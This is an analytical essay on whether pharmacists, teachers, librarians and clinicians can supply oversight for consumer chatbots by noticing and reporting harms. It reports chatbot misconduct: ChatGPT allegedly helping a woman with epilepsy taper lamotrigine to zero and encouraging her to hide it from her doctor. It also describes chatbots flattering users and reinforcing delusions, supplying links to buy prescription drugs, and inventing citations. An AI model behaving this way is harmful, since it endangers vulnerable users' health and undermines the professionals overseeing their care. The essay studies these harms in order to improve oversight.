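# Trusted human intermediaries as oversight for consumer AI

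## The proposal and what oversight would require

Oversight of an AI system is the ability to notice when the system is doing harm and get it corrected, either for one user or for the product. A hospital or bank that installs an AI tool can assign someone to do this. But people usually use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through consumer deployment, meaning the system is released directly to the public with no institution supervising each use, so nobody has that job. Many of these users also see a pharmacist, teacher, librarian or doctor. The proposal is for those professionals to supply some of the missing oversight by noticing harm, stepping in, and reporting it to people who can change the product.

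Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old former Amazon software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026 after tapering off lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug. *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that ChatGPT helped her cut the dose from 400 mg towards zero and reassured her about warning signs, and that doctors said the taper was unsafe. A Chinese-language account, *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (凤凰网科技, 2026), adds that the schedule reduced the dose to zero within weeks, and that when Wan asked whether to restart the drug and taper more slowly, ChatGPT suggested another day without it. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October, alleging among other things that ChatGPT encouraged her to hide the taper from her doctor. No court has ruled on that allegation. OpenAI says it has since withdrawn the model involved and that newer models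 do better.

Wan had a specialist doctor. Before the taper, she had used ChatGPT to draft a message asking him to change her antidepressant. He agreed to a change but thought the dose she wanted was too low to work, and she asked the chatbot to comment on his reply. A professional was therefore involved, in a sense, but he could not see her conversation with the chatbot.

If a pharmacist had noticed a missed lamotrigine refill, asked about it, and heard the whole plan, the pharmacist could have phoned the doctor that afternoon. But the pharmacist would also have learned that a mass-market product was writing taper schedules for anti-seizure drugs, and quite possibly nothing would have been done about that. The computer scientist Reiter points out in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that the UK and many other countries require reports of harmful incidents with medicines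 and medical devices, and that no comparable requirement covers chatbots.

### Who the users and the intermediaries are

An intermediary here is a professional whom a person already trusts and who stands between that person and an AI system or, as is nearly always the case with consumer chatbots, beside them as they use it. A vulnerable user is someone whom a chatbot is more likely to harm, or who is less able to notice or report the harm, because of age, illness, crisis or limited literacy. People who are more likely to be harmed are often also less able to notice or report it. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old with a first episode of psychosis who came to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot while his medication seemed to do little. He had a clinical team, and a school counsellor had treated him earlier for social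 anxiety, but it was his parents who reported that he was growing secretive.

Many people ask chatbots about health, and their number is fairly well measured, at least in the United States. The health policy organisation KFF found that 32% of adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). In a June poll, KFF (2026) found that 29% did so at least monthly. The questions differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that most people who do this at all do it regularly. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, also from June. It found that people use chatbots to diagnose themselves and to understand lab results, and that nearly all who use them for health find them helpful. NORC's *One Year Later,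 Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest recent increases among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over. Worldwide, more than 40 million people a day turn to ChatGPT for health information, according to OpenAI's own analysis.

Figures for emotional support are older and less certain. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa, 2026) cites a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article that ranked emotional support and companionship as the top use of general-purpose chatbots but gave no number of users. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' chatbot use in psychiatry, repeats OpenAI's 2025 disclosure that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users express suicidal thoughts to it in a given week. Given the review's figure of 700 million weekly users, that is about a million people.

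It is harder to estimate how many pupils use chatbots for schoolwork. Bockting and colleagues also cite a 2025 Common Sense Media survey for the claim that over 70% of teenagers use generative AI tools and half trust them, but the survey was about AI companions, so it is a poor guide to schoolwork use.

Some of the people who rely most on chatbots for health advice probably have no doctor to act as the intermediary, which complicates the proposal. In polls, people say they use chatbots mainly for quick answers, but KFF also found that trouble affording or getting care plays a part, particularly for younger adults, and that uninsured people are among the groups more likely to seek mental health advice from AI. NORC found slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care. A pharmacist or librarian, who takes questions from anyone who walks in, might reach a few of them.

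Wan's outcome was extreme, but changing a prescription on a chatbot's advice is less unusual. The Korea Daily's *AI prescription drugs* (2026) reports a Korea Consumer Agency survey of 500 adults who had used AI to buy or take medicines or supplements. Of these, 110 (22%) had stopped or changed a prescription drug without consulting a professional, and 56 of them later reported ill effects. The largest group, about 30 people, had heartburn, indigestion or other mild symptoms, and about 16 people needed further treatment, although the headline calls the effects serious. The survey can't show that changing the drug caused the symptoms, and 22% is not a rate for the general public, because everyone surveyed was already using AI for medicines or supplements. Still, pharmacists missed the chance to talk to many of these users.

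### Controlling access, correcting the user, reporting the harm

People who say that professionals should "oversee" chatbot use can mean quite different jobs by it.

Controlling access means deciding whether someone can use the system or act on what it produces. A teacher can keep a chatbot out of a lesson, and a pharmacist can refuse to hand over a drug without a prescription. Consumer deployment removes most of this control, since the pupil has the same chatbot on a phone at home. It can also help people bypass the controls that remain. When the Korea Consumer Agency asked four services how to buy prescription drugs that may not be sold online, ChatGPT and Perplexity supplied links in all three test queries, Claude did so in one, and Gemini in none.

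Most professionals would recognise guiding or correcting the user as their ordinary work. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) cites an example from a study of ChatGPT's answers on medication. Asked whether a patient could take Paxlovid, a COVID-19 antiviral, with the heart drug verapamil, the chatbot reported no interaction, but any prescriber would have seen the danger. Drug Topics (2025) describes a patient in acute pain who got inconsistent advice from Google, ChatGPT and health professionals, and eventually went to a pharmacist to sort it out. In psychiatry, the correction can take up a good part of the appointment. Patients arrive saying that they need lithium, or that ChatGPT has diagnosed bipolar disorder, and the psychiatrist first has to explain how diagnosis works.

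The patient-safety organisation ECRI relies on this second kind of work. Its *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* advises users to always verify a chatbot's answers with a knowledgeable source. That's sensible, but it depends on the user taking the answer to that source. In the Korean survey, only 30% spoke to a doctor or pharmacist before buying a medicine.

Reporting harm is the job that can protect people the intermediary will never meet. A pharmacist who talks one customer out of a chatbot's bad tapering plan helps that customer, but the chatbot will produce the same plan for the next person who asks. Reporting is also the job for which professionals have the fewest resources, and it accounts for most of the difficulty in the proposal.

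None of this involves a reviewer who sees each output and can block it, as some research trials do. Bockting and colleagues note that clinicians reviewed every message for safety in the first randomised trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot, and for that reason doubt that the design is feasible outside a trial. Reiter describes a trial by Brodeur and colleagues in which 100 patients used a Google system to prepare for an appointment while physicians watched live and could stop the session. The physicians stopped no sessions, but in three cases they added safety information or corrected a minor error.

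This oversight would be hard to provide for the public. Every day, 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health, and watching each of them for ten minutes would fill more than 800,000 eight-hour shifts a day.

So intermediaries mostly find out afterwards, if they find out at all. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who reached an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. By then, the chatbot had apparently reinforced his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Finding out afterwards is not always too late, though. Wan's taper took weeks, and at any point during it someone who knew could have argued for restarting the drug.

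### From a harmed user to a changed product

A harm leads to a better product only if several steps happen in order. The professional has to learn that the person used a chatbot, recognise that harm followed and that the chatbot may have contributed, and report it somewhere. Someone then has to analyse the reports together and see a pattern, and the developer has to act on it. A break anywhere in this reporting chain stops the product from being corrected.

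A break in the chain need not stop help to the individual. A pharmacist who never files a report can still call the doctor. Even one who never hears ChatGPT mentioned can notice that a patient with epilepsy has stopped collecting her tablets, and ask why. Helping patients in this way requires little that good pharmacists don't already do. Correcting AI products requires the whole chain, so evidence that the proposal helps patients is not evidence that it corrects products.

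The steps also differ in how much is lost when they fail. Suppose, for illustration, that professionals learn of half the harmful conversations, recognise the harm in half of those, and report half of what they recognise. Then one harmful conversation in eight produces a report. That might be tolerable, because the analyst is looking for a pattern and doesn't need every case. Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale, has always worked from incomplete reporting. But if the last two steps fail, because nobody analyses the reports or the developer ignores the result, all the reports are wasted.

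### Who has proposed it

The closest thing to a formal proposal comes from Bockting and colleagues, who work in psychiatry, computing and technology policy. In August 2026 they called for a public register where health professionals, consumers and family members could report adverse events involving chatbots, as people already do for medicines. (An adverse event is harm that follows use of a product, whether or not the product caused it.) They argue that defences against emotional harm from chatbots are reactive and poorly suited to the technology, while accounts of suicides and psychosis accumulate. Their one-sentence call doesn't specify who would run the register or whether developers would have to respond to reports.

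Including families seems right, given that parents noticed the 19-year-old's secrecy. Professionals can also compare cases, while a parent sees only one child. A pharmacist who hears about a second chatbot-written tapering schedule in a month has some reason to think the fault is in the product.

Reiter's proposal would have more legal force. Governments would require vendors to report safety problems and to make it easy for users to report them too, and would perhaps extend existing product-safety schemes to chatbots. User feedback currently goes only to the vendors, who treat it as commercially sensitive. Reiter also thinks the best representative data would come from health providers' existing patient records. Neither proposal mentions teachers or librarians. Extending the idea to them would need separate evidence, because schools and libraries have no equivalent of health providers' habit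 of reporting drug reactions.

A more general argument for spreading oversight across many people comes from philosophy of science. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* compares two ways of resisting misinformation. In the centralised one, an AI system, perhaps guided by expert consensus, decides what counts as misinformation and suppresses it. The paper argues that this approach is circular. To know that a flagged claim is misinformation, the designers must know that the flagging process is reliable, but to know that, they must know that the claims it flags are misinformation. Testing helps only a little, because designers can check only a tiny sample of the decisions.

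The alternative is many human "knowledge intermediaries", who carry information from researchers to the public and contest one another's versions of it. They are good at making sound information credible to a particular audience with its own worries and background, which researchers often are not. On this view, no single intermediary has to be reliable, because trust rests on the process of contestation, in which AI is one more fallible participant.

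The circle applies at least partly to pharmacists and chatbots. A developer who relies on an automated filter to find dangerous medical advice learns only about the failures that the filter can detect, while a pharmacist who sees the patient can notice problems independently. But the paper's intermediaries are newspapers, podcasts and campaign groups, which correct a public debate without anyone having to change a product. A reporting chain ends with an analyst and a developer who must decide something, so the proposal for chatbots is a hybrid that combines scattered observers with central judgement.

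The paper also describes what it calls the symmetry problem, which is that bad intermediaries can copy whatever good ones do to win trust. It argues that there is usually no neutral way to tell them apart, and that pretending otherwise is worse. That may be true of vaccine politics, but it's too pessimistic about drug interactions, where pharmacology often settles who is right. The symmetry does appear in the chatbot's own position, since ChatGPT became the trusted intermediary between Wan and her doctor. She came to regard it as a friend, phoned her parents less, and asked it for a second opinion on her doctor's reply.

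### The case for building safety in first

The rival view is that developers should remove these failures before release, so that nobody downstream has to catch them. In the same article where they call for a register, Bockting and colleagues also argue that general-purpose chatbots should count as high-risk, like medical devices, and be scientifically evaluated for harm before release. Regulators do not currently treat them that way. Even a product sold as therapy can launch without a randomised trial, as Slingshot AI's therapy chatbot did after a beta test with 50,000 users.

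This has considerable merit, because a register works only after people have been harmed, and a flaw in a chatbot reaches every user on the day of release. Some flaws are also easy to find. In the Korean inspection, ChatGPT and Perplexity gave medical information based on symptoms alone, without asking about age, existing conditions or current medicines. A consumer agency found this with a list of test questions, and a developer could have run the same list. It would waste pharmacists' time to have them discover this flaw one customer at a time.

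The rival view is weaker on harms that build up slowly in real lives. Reiter observes that most studies of harm from health chatbots use people pretending to be patients, whereas real patients care more about the answer and bring their own knowledge and preconceptions. Wan and ChatGPT exchanged more than 270,000 messages over three years, and the taper came near the end. A pre-release test could include a request to come off lamotrigine in a few weeks, and developers should not release a model that fails it. But it is much harder to simulate the three years before the request, or the patient's decision about what to tell her doctor. Regulators still collect reports on medicines after they have gone through trials and gone on sale, for much the same reason.

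## What teachers, librarians, pharmacists and clinicians see and what they miss

Professionals can report harm from a chatbot only if they learn that someone used one. Doctors and therapists mostly depend on patients to tell them. Pharmacists can sometimes guess from an odd request, and teachers from an odd essay. Library patrons often bring librarians a chatbot's mistake without knowing that a chatbot made it.

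### Doctors and therapists

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February. In it, 29% said that no patient had ever told them about using AI. While 30% thought that most of their patients were probably using it, only 8% said that most of their patients acknowledged it. The association takes this gap as evidence of substantial unreported use.

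That comparison is weaker than it looks. Yam puts the share of US adults who ever use chatbots for health at 34%, and at only 44% among those under 30. In an ordinary practice, then, most patients have no such use to acknowledge, so some of the physicians may be overestimating. The 29% is harder to dismiss. If a physician sees 60 patients a week and a third of them have used a chatbot for health, a patient could have mentioned it in about a thousand visits a year, yet nobody did. Some, but surely not all, of these physicians probably work in specialties with little conversation.

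The share of patients who say they keep AI use from their doctors varies a great deal with the question. Phreesia, which sells check-in software to clinics, reports that 48% of people who use AI for health don't tell their doctor what the chatbot said. Zocdoc's *The Health Secret 1 in 5 Patients Keep From Their Doctors*, a survey for a company that books medical appointments, found that slightly more than one in five patients had hidden AI use from a doctor, and that almost another quarter would. Only a little over a quarter of Zocdoc's patients had asked AI about their health at all, so if the one in five is a share of all patients, most of the users have hidden it. That would be a higher rate than Phreesia's, even though hiding AI use is narrower than not mentioning it.

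The highest figure comes from Poland. *Generative AI use before medical visits* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) surveyed 1,044 adults, recruited mainly through Instagram. Of the 519 who had used AI before a medical visit, 82.5% answered "No" when asked whether they had told a physician. However, the questionnaire did not establish that the visit took place, and the researchers warn against reading the answer as a rate of concealment. For the United States, about half seems a fair working figure, though it rests on one company's survey.

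Many users never see a doctor. In an early 2026 KFF poll reported by TribLive, 58% of adults who took physical health advice from AI followed up with a professional, as did 42% of those who got mental health information. Gallup surveyed more than 5,500 adults in late 2025 and estimated that about 14 million Americans had skipped a visit to a provider after using AI. If 58% see a professional and half of them mention the chatbot, clinicians hear about it from roughly three in ten people who use one for physical health. If Phreesia's figure already counts people who saw no doctor, the share is closer to half.

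The three in ten patients who speak up probably don't resemble the silent ones; if they did, they would be enough for spotting a pattern. Yam found that 18% of US adults use chatbots for health matters they are uncomfortable talking about, so doctors are likely to miss embarrassing subjects. Age matters too. In Zocdoc's survey, 77% of the youngest adults had hidden their AI use from a provider or said they would, about twice the rate of older generations, and KFF found that younger adults were more likely to skip the follow-up.

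When patients don't tell their doctor about using AI, it is mostly because they expect a bad reaction. Wójcik and colleagues looked at 235 people who answered "No" about telling a physician and had not avoided a visit because of AI. The most common reason was fear of a negative response from the physician (86.4%), and 74.9% were reluctant to undermine the physician's authority. Patients in Zocdoc's survey worried that the doctor would judge them, disapprove of them or dismiss them. Most doctors don't seem to feel that way. In the same survey, 77% of providers felt positively about patients asking AI medical questions, and nearly four in five wanted to be told. However, 63% said that these patients need longer visits to deal with misinformation.

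Adam Rodman, an internist in Boston, told Zocdoc that patients often say that information they got from AI came from somewhere else. This may not matter much for the patient's own care, because a doctor can correct a bad idea about blood pressure tablets wherever it came from. But a doctor who hears "I read somewhere that I could stop these" cannot report a problem with any particular AI product.

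Psychologists don't seem much more likely than physicians to hear that their patients use AI. The American Psychological Association surveyed psychologists in April 2026, and 77% reported that their patients use it, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. A psychologist with a single such patient presumably counts towards the 77%, so the equivalent figure for the physicians is 71%, which is everyone except the 29% who had never heard it from a patient. Health Populi's *Most Psychologists Say Their Patients Use AI for Mental Health Support* (2026) reports 1,242 respondents, and Mega Doctor News' *Patients Increasingly Use Chatbots as Therapists, Psychologists Report* reports that more than 22,000 psychologists were invited. Fewer than 6% answered, and those with something to say about AI were probably more likely to do so.

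Young people rarely tell adults that they ask chatbots for mental health advice. *The Parallel Consultation* describes a November 2025 national survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, in which 19.2% had asked a chatbot for such advice. Of those, 63.3% had told nobody. Users were also more likely than non-users to have discussed their mental health with a physician in the previous six months, so at least some of them probably talked to a doctor about how they felt without mentioning the chatbot.

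The obvious remedy is for clinicians to ask patients about their AI use, but these surveys mostly count what patients volunteer and provide much less information about how often clinicians ask. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that AI use is not yet a standard question at a first psychiatric appointment. This seems to be partly because clinicians don't feel equipped to deal with the answer. *Clinicians' Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI*, a review of research in mental health care, found that clinicians want to know enough about AI to ask patients about it and correct misinformation, but many have had limited training. In the American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026), 80% of psychiatrists were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training. Among physicians surveyed by the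 American Medical Association, 27% had received no AI training from any source.

Adding a question about AI use to an intake form, beside those about alcohol and supplements, probably takes little training, but knowing how to respond when someone answers yes is harder.

### Pharmacists

A dispensing record lists what a pharmacy supplied, in what dose and quantity, and when. It doesn't show whether the customer took the tablets, why she stopped, or what else she bought online.

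This weakens even the most promising case for pharmacists, the missed refill. Someone who collects a 90-day supply of an anti-seizure drug and then follows a chatbot's schedule down to zero within weeks will be off the drug before the next refill is due. A slower taper also delays the gap in refills, because a patient on half the dose takes twice as long to finish the box. The refill record works best when somebody stops abruptly near the end of a supply. A taper as fast as Bowen Wan's could easily have shown up in the refill record too late.

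Pharmacists can learn more from a short conversation at the counter. If they ask how someone is actually taking a drug, they may hear about a skipped dose, a self-directed taper, or a herbal supplement that interacts badly with the prescription. If they then ask where the idea came from, the customer may mention a chatbot or even show them the conversation on a phone. Seeing the phone gives the pharmacist the product's name and the exact advice, which a doctor who hears only "I read somewhere" doesn't get.

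Several things can keep a customer from talking to the pharmacist. A relative may collect the prescription, a courier may deliver it, or the customer may not want others in the queue to overhear the question. When people use several pharmacies, each pharmacist sees only part of their history. Customers who do ask a pharmacist about a chatbot's advice have already decided to check it, so they need this safeguard least. Most people in the Korean survey never asked before buying.

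Yam found that 22% of US adults use chatbots for information about treatments, and Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing*, a medical publisher's account of its own survey, says that 54% of patients research side effects with AI. Doctors are fairly relaxed about this. Of the nine patient uses of AI that the American Medical Association listed, questions about medicines and side effects were the most welcome, with 68% of physicians in favour at least some of the time. By contrast, nearly half would rarely or never want patients to use AI to interpret a pathology report. If doctors tend to accept patients using AI for medication questions, pharmacists are the people most likely to see the mistakes.

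Pharmacists know their older customers best, because older people take the most long-term medicines and so visit most often. But only 17% of Americans aged 65 and over use chatbots for health, and a 25-year-old who does use one may visit the pharmacy only twice a year.

### Teachers

Teachers spend far more time with the people in their care than pharmacists or doctors do, but they see chatbot use mostly through schoolwork. A pupil may hand in an essay that doesn't sound like her, give a confident answer she can't explain, or list a source that doesn't exist. These signs justify little more than suspicion, because a teacher can't tell from the essay which product wrote it or whether another person did.

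Teachers also find it harder than doctors to learn about chatbot use by asking. Patients who fear their doctor's disapproval are usually mistaken, but pupils who admit to using a chatbot on an essay may well lose marks. As long as the teacher is also the examiner, pupils have a good reason to keep quiet, probably even about uses that have nothing to do with cheating.

Some schools provide a chatbot with a dashboard that lets staff see what pupils type. The dashboard doesn't cover pupils' own accounts on their phones at home, where conversations about loneliness or self-harm are more likely. In a class of 30 with the same habits as the 12- to 21-year-olds in the survey, about six pupils would have asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and three or four of those six would have told nobody. Some of those surveyed had left school, so the numbers for an actual class could differ, but a teacher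 who knows of no pupil who has done this probably has a few.

Surveys of teachers' opinions about AI are little help in estimating how much teachers know about their pupils' use of it. *Library Workers in Times of Hype* (Noe, Gibson and Monnier) cites a Pew finding that 25% of American schoolteachers say AI does more harm than good. A teacher can hold that opinion, or the opposite one, without knowing how any pupil uses AI on a phone at night.

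Teachers do have an advantage in noticing change. They see the same child every weekday for most of a year and can compare her with last term and with 29 others of the same age. A pupil who stops talking to friends, falls asleep in lessons, or can no longer begin a paragraph unaided will stand out. But a divorce or a new games console could produce the same signs as a chatbot. Schools have a routine for passing on such worries, usually to a counsellor or to whoever handles child protection, but it focuses on the child, so chatbots won't come up unless somebody asks about them.

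### Librarians and the books that don't exist

Librarians can encounter AI errors without patrons disclosing any AI use. 404 Media's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI Hallucinated Books* quotes Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian who has received requests for nonexistent books since late 2022 from people who didn't realise that AI had invented them. The problem got worse in the summer of 2025, after special editions of the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* carried an AI-generated reading list that attributed fake titles to real authors. Some readers who asked for those titles may never have used a chatbot, so asking about their own AI use would not have revealed the cause.

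The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT generates 15% of the reference questions it receives by email, Vergano reports in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*. Only some of those questions contain invented citations, so 15% is an upper limit on the share of the library's emailed questions that contain citations ChatGPT made up. The requests have continued despite publicity. Ojala (2026) had expected library users to learn and make them less often, but admits in *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem*, a trade magazine column, that this was wrong.

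Recognising a fake reference takes skill and a surprising amount of time. The Library of Virginia has described one early case in which the journal, issue and date all matched a real publication and the supposed author was a noted historian of American law. The citation had none of the garbled details that usually appear when a reader has misremembered something. Emilia Marcyk, who runs reference services at Michigan State University's libraries, used to assume that any citation someone sent her existed somewhere. She says in *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (Roth, 2026) that she can now explain where a real article should be and that it isn't there, but can't prove that it doesn't exist. The problem is harder for archives, because a letter or case file may exist in only one copy, so its absence from other collections is little evidence that it's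 fake.

An invented reference that wastes someone's afternoon does little harm, but it is unusually good evidence because a librarian can check it without knowing anything about the person who brought it. With a patient who has psychosis, by contrast, an underlying illness or a change of medication could also explain the symptoms. Developers already know that chatbots make up citations, but a tally from librarians might show which products still do it and how often the fakes reach people who believe them.

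Librarians miss more serious errors. Noe and colleagues point out that people often come to libraries for legal and medical advice, but a patron who believed a chatbot's bad answer about an eviction has no reason to come. Marcyk says, though, that some patrons now come to verify an answer they already have in mind. In American Libraries' *Exercising Agency with AI* (2026), Brandy McNeil says New York Public Library staff warn people about letting AI write their résumés and cover letters unchecked.

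Librarians may be losing contact with some of the people they would most need to see. *Using Stories from the Library Community to Build AI Policy* (Wilson, 2026) presents early results from a survey of 555 library workers by the Library Freedom Project, a privacy group openly critical of AI. Respondents said that patrons were less likely to ask librarians for help, and more likely to ignore a library's own chat service because they took it for AI. These are the impressions of people who chose to answer a survey from a group critical of AI, so they may exaggerate the change, but its direction is plausible.

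Libraries choose to keep little record of even their regular visitors. The American Library Association's *Privacy* extends confidentiality to reference questions and interviews as well as loans, and the association has recognised a right to privacy since 1939. It reasons that people aren't free to read if reading may damage their reputation, lose them their job or lead to prosecution. Someone looking up bankruptcy or abortion needs to trust that the question will stay private, and a library can't leak or surrender a record it never made. New York also protects this confidentiality by law. *Spotlight on Privacy and Confidentiality of Library Records*, from SALS, a library system in the state, quotes the statute, which makes records of reference queries confidential, with exceptions, if they contain names or other identifying details.

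The drawback is that a librarian can't see that the same man has asked for books about the same imaginary conspiracy every week since March. But a list of invented titles doesn't have to include patrons' names, so it seems compatible with both the principle and New York's wording. The Library of Virginia intends to ask researchers to say when a source came from AI, which would make invented titles easier to count. But it also expects to limit the time staff spend on verification, so they would confirm fewer fakes.

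### Spotting a wrong answer

A professional who hears about a chatbot's bad advice can help only if they recognise that it is bad. In 2026, ECRI surveyed 124 people in healthcare, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had seen an AI output that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision.

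These answers concern tools that staff use, not consumer chatbots. Respondents had most often encountered software that writes up consultation notes (37%), followed by decision support built into patient records and chatbots for clinicians (31% each). Although the respondents were largely safety specialists and the systems operated around them at work, 35% couldn't say whether they had come across an error. A family doctor has less to go on when judging a conversation that a patient had with a chatbot at home.

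Zocdoc's providers sound much more confident, since 83% say they have had to correct AI misinformation that a patient brought in. The two results may be compatible. When a patient says antibiotics will cure her cold, any doctor can check that one clear claim against what he already knows, but he has to search a page of automated notes to find an error. The 83% figure is also based only on mistakes that doctors noticed.

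Experiments can count the mistakes that doctors don't notice, because the researchers know which answers are wrong. Much of this work concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or one's own better judgement. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomised trial from Pakistan, run in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants chose to look at the recommendations.

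Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Because only half of the cases contained errors, the drop in score on those cases was presumably about twice the average. The result is worrying given the training, but both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how the same doctors would have done without its advice.

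*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then again after seeing an AI system's answer with its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own mistakes but changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

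In 48 cases, a physician started out right and the system was wrong. When the physicians thought that none of the citations supported the system's answer, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought that at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The researchers don't regard this as blanket deference, since the physicians clearly discriminated between answers. But they judged by whether the citations seemed to fit, and a wrong answer can come with a citation that seems to fit. The numbers are small, and nobody assigned the citations at random, so the questions with convincing wrong answers may have been harder.

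These findings may not fully apply to a pharmacist or doctor whose patient shows them advice from ChatGPT. In both studies the physicians were using the AI to reach their own answer, and they may well be more suspicious of advice a patient brings in, partly out of professional pride. But consumer chatbots can also supply links, and a busy clinician who glances at a reputable-looking source is in much the same position as Chanda and colleagues' dermatologists. A reasonable guess is that professionals catch most advice that contradicts something they know well, and do much worse at the edge of their expertise.

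Warnings can help when they are built into the software. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* repeated the six-case design with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, which the researchers calculated from the judgements of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9. A hospital could build something similar into its own tools, but a pharmacist who hears about a chatbot conversation from a customer has no such rating to consult.

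### Harm that builds up slowly

An expert can recognise a wrong dose from a single screenshot, but not dependence, because every message may be harmless. Someone might ask a chatbot how to word an email, then whether a friend was being rude, then whether to go out on Friday, and get sensible replies. The harm, if there is any, is that they have stopped asking anyone else, and an expert can see that only by knowing whom they used to ask.

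Delusions may develop in a similar way. *The Parallel Consultation* describes a proposed "amplification spiral", in which a chatbot picks up the user's language, tailors its replies to him and keeps agreeing, so that the belief becomes more elaborate over many conversations. A psychiatrist who read one page of these conversations might see only excessive politeness. The evidence so far consists of case reports and media accounts. The review cites a count of 26 apparent instances of psychosis and two of depression and suicide amid heavy chatbot use, but this count can't show how common the problem is or that chatbots cause it.

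Users are unlikely to report problems themselves. In the survey of 12- to 21-year-olds, 91.7% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice called it somewhat or very helpful, and the investigators suspect that flattery accounts for some of that. In the American Psychological Association's survey, 97% of psychologists thought chatbots could reinforce negative behaviour, according to Health Populi. That figure is a prediction and doesn't show how many had seen this happen to a patient.

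Even a professional who notices a decline will struggle to say what caused it. *The Parallel Consultation* also cites a survey of 20,847 US adults in which more frequent AI users had a 30% greater risk of moderate depression. Heavy use may make people depressed, or depressed people may turn to AI for company. A therapist with one such patient faces the same question with far less data. Professionals can report an adverse event without proving its cause, but most people hesitate to report something they only half believe.

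The professionals who know a person well tend not to be the ones who understand the harm. Teachers can see a child change over a year but have no clinical training. Pharmacists know a great deal about drugs but see most customers for a few minutes. Therapists who meet a patient every week have both kinds of knowledge and are probably the best placed to notice dependence on a chatbot. But they see few people, and many users have turned to a chatbot because they couldn't get or afford a therapist.

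Doctors could catch some of what they miss by asking about chatbot use more than once. *The Parallel Consultation* describes an approach in which the clinician keeps returning to the subject, asks without disapproval, starts with what the patient gets out of it, and invites the patient to bring prompts and replies to the next visit. This is expert opinion, and nobody has yet shown that it improves psychiatric outcomes. Still, if a patient says in June that ChatGPT is the only one who understands her, a doctor who noted in January that she used it for recipes can see that her use has changed.

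The table compares the four professions, with doctors and therapists together as clinicians.

| Profession | Typical contact | Harms visible | Harms missed | Existing habit of reporting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teachers | Most weekdays in term, with the same pupils for a year or more | Copied or invented schoolwork; a pupil who withdraws or can't work unaided | Private use at home, especially for mental health advice | Worries about a child go to a counsellor or child-protection lead; no routine for products |
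| Librarians | Brief, irregular and often anonymous | Invented books, articles and archive records | Bad advice that the patron believed; changes in one person over time | Mostly informal warnings among colleagues |
| Pharmacists | A few minutes, often monthly for people on long-term medicines | Bad advice on doses, interactions or supplements, if the customer mentions it; some missed refills | Tapers that use up an existing supply; the reason for a gap; emotional dependence | Suspected drug reactions go to the medicines regulator |
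| Clinicians | A few short visits a year with a doctor; often weekly sessions with a therapist | False claims that patients repeat; self-diagnosis; for therapists, some dependence | Use that patients hide or credit to another source; people who skip the visit | Suspected drug reactions go to the regulator, and safety incidents to the employer |

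## Alerts from a chatbot to a school or a chosen contact

Professionals mostly learn about chatbot use from people who choose to mention it, and many people don't. The company that runs the chatbot doesn't depend on disclosure, because its computers handle the whole conversation. So the system itself could start the reporting chain by alerting a person when something looks wrong. OpenAI does this for some adults and teenagers, and England's Department for Education expects it of the AI products that pupils use in school.

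In principle, this could also pick up harms that build up slowly, because software can compare this week's messages with last spring's.

### Trusted Contact

Trusted Contact lets an adult ChatGPT user name one person for OpenAI to notify if the user seems to be at risk of suicide. As OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains, anyone aged 18 or over (19 in South Korea) can nominate another adult in the settings, such as a friend, relative or caregiver. The nominee has a week to accept, and the feature stays off until they do. It works only on personal accounts, according to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, so it doesn't cover the shared workspaces that employers and universities buy.

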